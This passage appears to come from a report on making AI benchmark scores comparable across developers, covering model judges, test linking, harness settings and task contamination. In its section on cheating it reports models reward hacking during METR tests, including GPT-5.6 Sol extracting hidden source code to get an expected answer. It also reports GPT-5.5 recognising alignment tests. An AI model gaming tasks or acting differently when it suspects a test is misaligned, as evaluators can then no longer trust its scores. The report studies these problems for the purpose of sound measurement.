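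Judges can limit reliability in the same way as harnesses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments by nine model judges, which rated answers from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.600, however many questions were used. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and with only the six current judges the limit was 0.798. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers instead of rating each alone, so the limit depends on the scoring method.

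Differences in judges' strictness can be even larger. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the judges' general tendency to score high or low explains more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score under the default settings. Two developers who used the same judge would remove this source of variance from their comparison, even if the judge was harsh.

There is too little evidence to say much about safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for five models tested in four harnesses on four safety benchmarks, with a 95% range of 0 to 0.879, which covers almost all possible values. The largest share of the variation, about 59%, came from different models doing well on different benchmarks. Doubling the number of harnesses and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the projected coefficient only to 0.51. If these estimates are roughly right, asking which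 model is "safer" overall may be the wrong question, and a suite should report each kind of safety separately.

### What American schools found out about linking tests

The two developers discussed so far used the same tasks. Developers often use different tasks, and aligning their scores then means linking two different tests. American schools have decades of experience with this, because each state chooses its own tests and sets its own standard for proficiency.

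*Uncommon Measures* (1999), a National Research Council study for Congress, examined whether different educational tests can be made equivalent or linked. It suggested criteria for judging a link and acknowledged that policymakers and educators have to decide how much imprecision they will tolerate. *Coming to Terms*, from the National Academies Press, names two technical concerns, accuracy and consistency. Accuracy depends on how many people took the tests. A link is consistent if it holds for every relevant group of test takers. The anchor model relies on the same assumption, since a link worked out on one developer's models has to hold for another's.

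The federal government links the states' standards through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test it gives to samples of students across the country. In an example from Yee and Cramer's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026), 70% of a state's students meet the state's standard. The top 70% of students in that state score 241 or more on the NAEP, so 241 is the NAEP equivalent of the state's standard. This method doesn't require comparing the two tests' questions, because the same population of students takes the place of the anchor.

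States set very different standards for calling a student "proficient". In 2022, the highest and lowest state standards for fourth-grade reading were 49 points apart on the NAEP's 500-point scale, while the NAEP's own "Basic" and "Proficient" levels are only 30 points apart. In the other three combinations of grade and subject, the gaps between states were 33, 49 and 52 points. A parent who compared the shares of proficient students in two states could easily conclude that the state with the lower standard had the better schools.

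The method has limits even with this much data. Yee and Cramer warn that states with the same test and the same standard can end up with different NAEP equivalents because of differences in teaching, chance in sampling, and what the two tests cover. They had to leave out 12 states for eighth-grade mathematics because Maine had given a different kind of test that year, and in the others too many students had taken a separate course exam, such as algebra, whose results were mixed in with the rest. An earlier edition, on the standards of 2005, reported gaps of 60 to 80 points and "an essential ambiguity" in putting state standards on one scale, according to the abstract in *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency*, an entry in MERLOT's catalogue of teaching materials.

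AI developers' danger thresholds resemble the states' standards, and a regulator could in principle map them in the same way. With a common test, it could work out which score corresponds to "High" at OpenAI and which to the first level of Google's framework. But a developer may have only three or four recent models to base the mapping on, whereas a state has thousands of students above and below its standard. Linking the states' standards also required a centrally run national test. A regulator that had such a test for AI could compare the models' scores on it directly, and would need links only to interpret the developers' own results and thresholds.

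### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links models

Even if no single test has been taken by every model, models can be linked through the tests that some of them share. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Suppose model 1 has scores on tests P and Q, and model 2 has scores on Q and R. The two models can be compared directly on Q. Their other scores then indicate how hard P and R are relative to Q, so models that took only P or only R can be placed on the same scale.

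Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch's index estimates a single capability number for each model together with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so those two scores indicate the same capability. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0 or 100% gives little information about a model's capability.

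Epoch fixes the scale by setting the scores of two "anchor models", Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values only set the units and don't show how much one laboratory's scores differ from another's.

The formula corrects for a benchmark's difficulty but has no term for who ran it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent setups, and others came from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same harness for different models. If a developer's harness adds a few points on one benchmark, the fit may treat them as noise, but a few points on every benchmark raise the model's estimated capability, and the published uncertainty range doesn't account for this error.

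How much this matters depends on the benchmark's slope. For a model that scores around 50%, an extra 5 points looks like about 1 extra point of capability on ARC-AGI and about 2.5 on WeirdML. That is small next to the 20-point capability gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it could change the order of two leading models. The index is therefore much better for tracking progress over several years than for deciding which current model is best.

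The index also can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others, because it gives each model a single number. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low score even if they are very capable in their field. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They see this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. When scores come from different harnesses, a harness that suits one company's models would produce the same pattern.

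Linking also fails when too few models connect the tests. According to a set of independent notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic made its own version of the index by adding hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but its internal data is too sparsely connected to the public data for its scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's. A reader could easily mistake one scale for the other because both use the same method.

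Epoch AI's summary of its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists a way of comparing scores "apples-to-apples" as work still to be done. One could add a laboratory term to the formula, but estimating it would require many cases in which two parties had tested the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that such cases are rare, so the estimate would mostly reflect the statisticians' initial assumptions about laboratories.

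## How much do judges and order change the results?

Every benchmark score depends on a judge deciding whether answers are good enough. The judge can be a program, a person or a model, and each kind makes different mistakes.

### Programs, people and models

A grading program gives the same result every time, but it checks only what its author thought of. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by five models as if they were real contributions. Nearly all the fixes had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests.

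The size of that gap depends on how one adjusts for the maintainers' strictness. METR had mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as a perfect score and rescaled the models' results to match. Without the rescaling, the gap is 35 points.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between companies. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the automated tests don't measure code quality. OpenAI would therefore probably compare better with Anthropic on the tests than in the maintainers' judgments.

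People can recognise faults that nobody wrote a test for, but they don't always agree. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks. The test measures how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, produce unsafe answers. Nine people judged the same 40 answers, and their reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.63 on whether it gave usable help and 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable. One person then labelled the remaining 819 answers alone, so most of the "ground truth" reflects one person's judgement.

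A model judge is cheap enough to mark every answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges of paired answers. The best setups cost about $0.001 to $0.015 per comparison, and the most accurate setup agreed with people's verdicts 71% of the time.

### How judge errors change a safety score

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes on a safety test. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. If a share p of a model's answers is really unsafe, then on average:

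observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 will report a rate of 6.4%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 will report 13%, even though it misses more of the unsafe answers, because false alarms add 9.5 percentage points. When 95% of the answers are safe, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correctly flagged answers.

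| True unsafe rate | Judge with 0.90 and 0.98 reports | Judge with 0.70 and 0.90 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

A developer that uses the better judge on a model that is unsafe 10% of the time will publish a rate of 10.8%. Another that uses the worse judge on a model that is unsafe 5% of the time will publish 13%, so the more dangerous model will look safer.

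Using the same judge for both models restores the right order but shrinks the gap. With the worse judge, a true difference of 5 points becomes 3, and a model that is twice as unsafe as the other looks only 1.2 times as unsafe. This matters for suites that grade by ratios. MLCommons divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model and calls the result "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5 and "Fair" from 1.5 to 3. With this judge, a model twice as unsafe as the reference would get "Good" instead of "Fair". Maple and colleagues acknowledge that relative grading doesn't remove errors that vary between models.

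Real model judges often raise many false alarms, flagging safe answers as unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models safer, people labelled 500 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts or which model produced each answer. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 answers they labelled safe and missed 3 of the 186 they labelled unsafe. With those error rates, a model that was unsafe 5% of the time would score about 18%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), on agents that keep a memory between tasks, reports 112 false alarms and 2 misses in one part of its audit. Both papers treat their published rates as upper bounds. An upper bound can reassure a regulator checking a model against a danger threshold, but it doesn't show which of two models is worse unless the judge raises false alarms equally often for both.

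Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge, a combination of several models, flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. The researchers had tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to increase false alarms. But these error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, and the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have had a lower false alarm rate on the benchmark's answers than on the ones people labelled.

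### Correcting the score with human labels

If a judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Applying the correction to the worse judge's 13% gives (0.13 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 5%. Developers need a calibration set to estimate the error rates, which means a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. If developers share the set, each can keep its own judge and still correct its scores to the same standard.

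Labelling is the most work. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Safety tests with few unsafe answers may need many more for a useful result. If people label 100 safe answers and the worse judge passes 90 of them, the judge's specificity has a standard error of 3 points. That alone gives the corrected 5% a standard error of nearly 5 points. Reducing the corrected figure's standard error to 1 point would take about 2,300 labelled safe answers.

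A shared set can also make a comparison worse, because a judge may be better at marking one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one no better than guessing has a J of 0. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. In one biology comparison, the shared correction produced a confident but wrong ranking of the models.

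Developers would therefore need labelled answers from every model they compare, at least until they had shown that the judge treats the models alike. A model judge would then save them much less work. They would also have to label answers again for each release, since a new model may write in a way that the judge marks less accurately.

### Style and self-preference

Soumik tested how much formatting affects judges' choices by giving them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Any gain in readability from markdown doesn't seem to explain the scores. On a sample of 30 pairs,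 two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

Judges also differed on length. Llama and both Gemini models favored longer answers that added little, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favored shorter ones. A developer whose model writes long, heavily formatted answers would therefore gain from choosing Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, but not much from choosing GPT-4o. These are older models, and newer ones may have different biases, but a suite that lets each developer pick its own judge makes this kind of advantage possible.

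A company's model may favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the average scores that ten judges gave to their own and to other models' answers. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. But these gaps don't separate bias from quality, since a judge that writes better answers should score them higher. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in quality.

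Some models do favor their own answers when judging, but less than raw comparisons suggest. Judges make more mistakes on hard questions, and some of those mistakes look like self-preference, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses other models of similar ability as a baseline. With this baseline, the measured self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B on a set of mathematics problems fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, and 5 of the 11 judges showed none. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, 7 of the 11 still showed a clear self-preference.

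*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) proposes a cleaner test for medical answers. It compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from outside judges. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain a difference between them. Developers could run this check before agreeing on a judge, though several models would have to mark every answer.

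The usual precaution is blinding, or hiding from the judge who produced the answer. METR's maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a fix. Blinding a model judge is easy, since the tester only has to remove names and labels, but the writing style may still reveal the author. A stronger precaution is to exclude the judge's own model from the comparison, as MLCommons does. But it can't exclude every model related to the judge, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges also favour models from the same family and models that behave similarly.

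### Several judges, or one that never changes

Using three judges instead of one triples the cost, and it reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is wrong on 10% of answers, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when they all get the same answers wrong.

Safety judges seem to fall somewhere in between. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between their verdicts on individual answers, and warns against taking any single judge's rate as the truth. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes several kinds of harmful request on which judges agreed with each other almost unanimously and consistently disagreed with human labels. Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, so a panel of judges needs some human labels too.

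Freezing the judge, so that every developer uses the same version with the same instructions, improves comparability more than accuracy, because the judge's errors remain but don't change from one release to the next. MLCommons reported that attacks raised unsafe answers by 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller increase doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

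A frozen judge also keeps its known faults. MLCommons left one attack out of its results because the judge couldn't handle it, and plans a new judge for the next version. MLCommons can keep the old scores useful by saving the old answers and marking them again with the new judge, which is much cheaper than testing the models again. It doesn't publish the judge's instructions or the models inside it, because developers might tune their own models to score well with it. Developers would need access to both to run the suite themselves. If the judge runs on a company's servers, that company could withdraw it.

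### Does a task count as solved if the model cheated?

A score also depends on what the judge accepts as success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Removing those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

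The rule on cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
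| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But two developers who tested this model on the same tasks could honestly publish results more than 20 times apart.

The choice of rule depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work should count a shortcut as a failure, while someone who fears what the model might do to reach a goal may care more about the shortcut itself. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice in this case.

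Even with a written rule on cheating, someone still has to find it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. It uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for suspicious behaviour, and several people then review the flagged behaviour. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that searched less carefully would miss more cheating and publish a higher capability score, and readers couldn't tell why from the score. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

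### Order within a question, a pair and a session

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test matters if a model favours one letter when guessing. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and picks A on the rest scores 70% if each of four letters is correct equally often. If a laboratory shuffles the options and happens to put the correct answer under A in 40% of the questions, the same model scores 76%. A suite can prevent this difference by fixing the order for everyone, and can balance the letters at the same time without extra runs. Testing every question with each option in each position is more thorough, but takes four times as many runs.

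When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the result. A judge that favours the first answer will help a developer that always puts its own model first. *Who Judges Matters* cites work from 2024 in which the order of answers changed rankings. Soumik found almost none of this bias in newer judges, with scores of 0.04 or less, but he tested them with pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Identical answers are easy to call a tie, so the test may miss a bias between different answers of similar quality. He also cites another 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges tended to choose whichever answer came first.

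The tester can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and keep the verdict only if it is the same both times. This doubles the number of judgments and produces more ties, which can hide a small real difference. Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments and removes the advantage of position on average, although individual verdicts may still be wrong.

If memory persists through a session, one test can also affect the next. A model may save notes during a coding test that help with a later security test. It may also recognise that it is being tested and remember this in later tests. OpenAI cites an evaluation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one condition, 52% of GPT-5.5's samples showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. If a model remembered this, tests late in the session would measure a more suspicious model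 than early ones.

The simplest way to control for order is to clear the memory before every test. MLCommons avoids the issue by sending each prompt separately, with no earlier conversation. But clearing the memory is unrealistic for a product that is supposed to remember, and could hide risks that build up over time. For such products, the suite can prescribe several orders. Four tests have 24 possible orders, but four well-chosen ones can put each test in every position once, though the developer still has to run all the tests four times.

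### Leaked and faulty tasks

Results also depend on when each model was trained relative to the suite's publication. If a model is trained a year after the suite comes out, its training data may include tasks and solutions collected from the internet. An earlier model's data is less likely to include them, but it may if the tasks came from material that was already public. Having the tasks in the training data is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

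OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents evidence that models had already seen material from one of the most widely reported benchmarks. The benchmark's tasks come from problems that open-source projects had already fixed in public, and many developers train their models on those projects' code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce either the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some of the tasks. This shows that the material had leaked to all three companies' models, but not how much it raised each score, so nobody can subtract the effect from a comparison.

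OpenAI also checked whether the tasks were fair. It picked 138 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark. The most common fault was an automated test that required a detail missing from the task description. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

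When a faulty task leaves out a detail needed to pass, a model that has seen the original fix can pass while an equally able model that hasn't seen it fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, and in one case its reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so a leak on this scale could produce a lead that looks like real progress.

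OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and labelled 200 as broken. Human engineers, working in parallel, labelled 249, which shows that identifying broken tasks also depends on judgment.

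The company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even if a model with that score failed only broken tasks, it would still have passed broken tasks making up about 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Faulty tasks can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and removing only the tasks that strong models fail would leave in the ones that raise scores.

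Keeping tasks private reduces contamination. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark on which the jailbreak test builds, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because its tasks were public. Developers also need access to the tasks if they are to run the suite themselves. To keep some tasks private when it tests open models, METR has to find a hosting company that won't store the data. Maintainers of a private suite also have to keep writing new tasks, which becomes expensive if experts write them.

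### How listening tests combine the controls

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes two voluntary Recommendations for tests in which people judge sound quality. Audio companies and researchers use them to compare methods of compressing sound. BS.1116 is for faults that are hard to hear, and BS.1534 is for more noticeable ones. The tests include several controls because a listener's opinion is harder to check than a computer program's output.

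In a BS.1116 test, the listener hears the original recording and then two unlabelled versions. One is the original again, called a hidden reference, and the other has been through the system under test. The listener grades both, and neither the listener nor the person running the session knows which is which. If a listener repeatedly grades the hidden reference lower than the other version, the organisers have reason to discard that listener's results. Under BS.1116, listeners should also be experts and receive training before the test.

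BS.1534 has listeners rate several versions of a recording, presented side by side in random order, from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden original and "anchors", which are copies with the frequencies above fixed cutoffs removed. The organisers exclude anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings. Both tests also have rules for the room, including its size, echo and background noise, and for the loudspeakers and volume.

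Testers running an AI suite could copy most of this. They could mix known safe and unsafe answers into the ones a judge marks, and reject any judge that got too many of them wrong. The already adopted fixes that METR included were hidden references of this kind, but METR used them to rescale the scores, not to screen the maintainers. The ITU's anchors partly serve the same purpose as an anchor model, because every laboratory can make the same degraded copy from the same recording.

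These listening tests require a trained panel, a suitable room and extra ratings for versions of known quality. Even then, two laboratories' scores may not match. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, so the same compression method can score higher in a session full of poor recordings than in one full of good ones. Companies that want to compare two methods closely still do best to have the same listeners rate both.

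## How much do test conditions change the results?

A change in one test condition can affect a model's score more than a new version of the model does. These conditions are the harness (the software that runs the model during the test), the tools, the amount of text the model may use, the number of attempts, the reasoning setting and the safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, ran GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in September 2026. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline results, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

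Both numbers measure how many actions the model needed relative to a human baseline, which is the median number among the people who completed each level, so neither is the share of games solved. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra is about two-thirds as good as a person.

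The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long sessions. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a session when the session gets too long.

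| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap | Approximate cost of the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points | $50,000 and $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points | $38,000 and $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points | $48,000 and $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points | $41,000 and $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points | $37,000 and $18,000 |
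| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points | $26,000 and $17,000 |

The headline figures come from different reasoning settings because ARC Prize quotes the best result in each harness. Using the maximum setting in both changes the gap only slightly, from 37.2 points to 35.9. But the effect of the reasoning setting depends heavily on the harness. Going from low to max adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness, while all six results in the Provider Adapter harness lie within 3.2 points of each other. Correcting for a different reasoning setting therefore requires knowing which harness was used. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so chance may explain some of the oddities, such as the higher score with no reasoning than with a little.

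OpenAI had explained in July why memory matters so much in these games, after examining how its GPT-5.6 Sol played them. The model's official score was 7.8%. The official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the session record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so readers can't tell how much each setting contributed.

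ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case of test conditions changing the results. A model will do badly at its games if it forgets what a button did three moves ago, but it can answer an exam question in one reply without remembering anything from earlier. Tests of the abilities that worry regulators most, such as carrying out long attacks on computer networks, are more like the games than like exam questions.

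### Tokens, attempts and tools

A test's budget is often a limit on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model can use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. OpenAI reports that raising the budget on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

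"Up to" means that 59% is the largest improvement, and the typical one may be much smaller. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points, though "improved performance by" suggests it is relative. From a starting score of 20%, a relative gain of 59% would lead to about 32%, and a gain of 59 points would lead to 79%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result there is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

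A large token budget also helps less if the model no longer has a record of what it did early in the run. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier context. A laboratory that tested without compaction would underestimate the model, however large the token budget.

Allowing more attempts raises a score when one success is enough. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes UK AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks that are shorter than the ranges. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of them on a single attempt and 90.5% at least once in five. The extra attempts added 23.8 points, more than GPT-5.5's 14.3-point lead over GPT-5.4 on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 also had the highest score of any model with five attempts but the second highest with one, although the margins of error are wide (12.9 and 15.9 points).

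Readers can't convert between a model's single-attempt and five-attempt success rates. If GPT-5.5 had a 66.7% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have solved 99.6% of the tasks within five attempts. It fell well short of that, presumably because it couldn't solve some tasks however often it tried.

Even the same runs can give quite different numbers, depending on how they are scored. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.5 on 11 long hacking challenges. The model solved 7 of them (64%) at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. GPT-5.4 solved 5 and averaged 9%. GPT-5.5 therefore solved 1.4 times as many challenges as GPT-5.4, but its average success rate was almost three times as high.

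OpenAI uses several scoring rules in a single system card. For its professional hacking challenges, it counts a success within 12 attempts. For CVE-Bench, which has the model attack web applications, it reports average success over three runs, because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. For its own cyber ranges, at least one success in 16 trials counts as a pass, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 ranges. UK AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's ranges in 1 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a range would have an 81% chance of passing it under OpenAI's 16-trial rule.

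OpenAI suggests that reports also give the expected cost per success, which would help account for repeated attempts. A 10% success rate is alarming if each attempt costs $50, but less so if each costs $50,000.

Tools can raise a score by taking over part of the work. ARC Prize leaves them off by default, but it also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such help. A model with internet access may also find the answers online.

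A company that runs someone else's model on its servers may change it in ways that are harder to notice, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory or cutting the length of text it can handle. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities at different providers. The network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* recommends a small trial run to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores. The trial run should catch a badly configured model, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores agree will also copy the developer's laboratory effect.

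The time allowed for elicitation can also affect results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. At least 20 are often necessary, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. An evaluator given 20 days with a rival's model could find more dangerous abilities just because it had longer to look.

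### Should everyone use the same harness?

ARC Prize gives the usual argument for a common harness, which is that a difference in scores can't come from one company's better software if every model plays through the same interface. METR similarly measures time horizons with a shared set of tasks and a few reusable harnesses. When it moved to new testing software, it retested models so that the old and new scores would stay comparable.

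The objection that a common harness understates some models has some merit here, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a session, and its products work that way. A harness that discards that reasoning measures how well the model works without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a dispute over the harness's neutrality, which centered on whether ARC Prize had connected to GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the two companies' models were tested under the same rules but differed in what they could retain during a session.

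François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings.

OpenAI compared Sol's score of 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores came from different games as well as different harnesses. Sol played the public games, while ARC Prize bases official results on semi-private games, which it doesn't publish. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but Sol had scored higher on them than on the official test even before OpenAI changed the settings, so it isn't clear whether to adjust Sol's score up or down.

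A tailored harness can also make a benchmark too easy to separate the best models. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in a harness that lets it run commands and edit files. ARC Prize hasn't verified this figure. If it is roughly right, Astra and Opus 5 are almost tied in harnesses that suit them, although they were more than 30 points apart in the Standard one. The models might be equally good at these games with suitable help, or the games might just be too easy in those harnesses to show a difference.

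In May 2026 OpenAI proposed choosing the conditions according to what the evaluator wants to claim:

| Claim | Conditions OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | the strongest credible harness, tools and budget |
| One model is better than another | the same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of them |
| The safeguards withstand attack | the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question |

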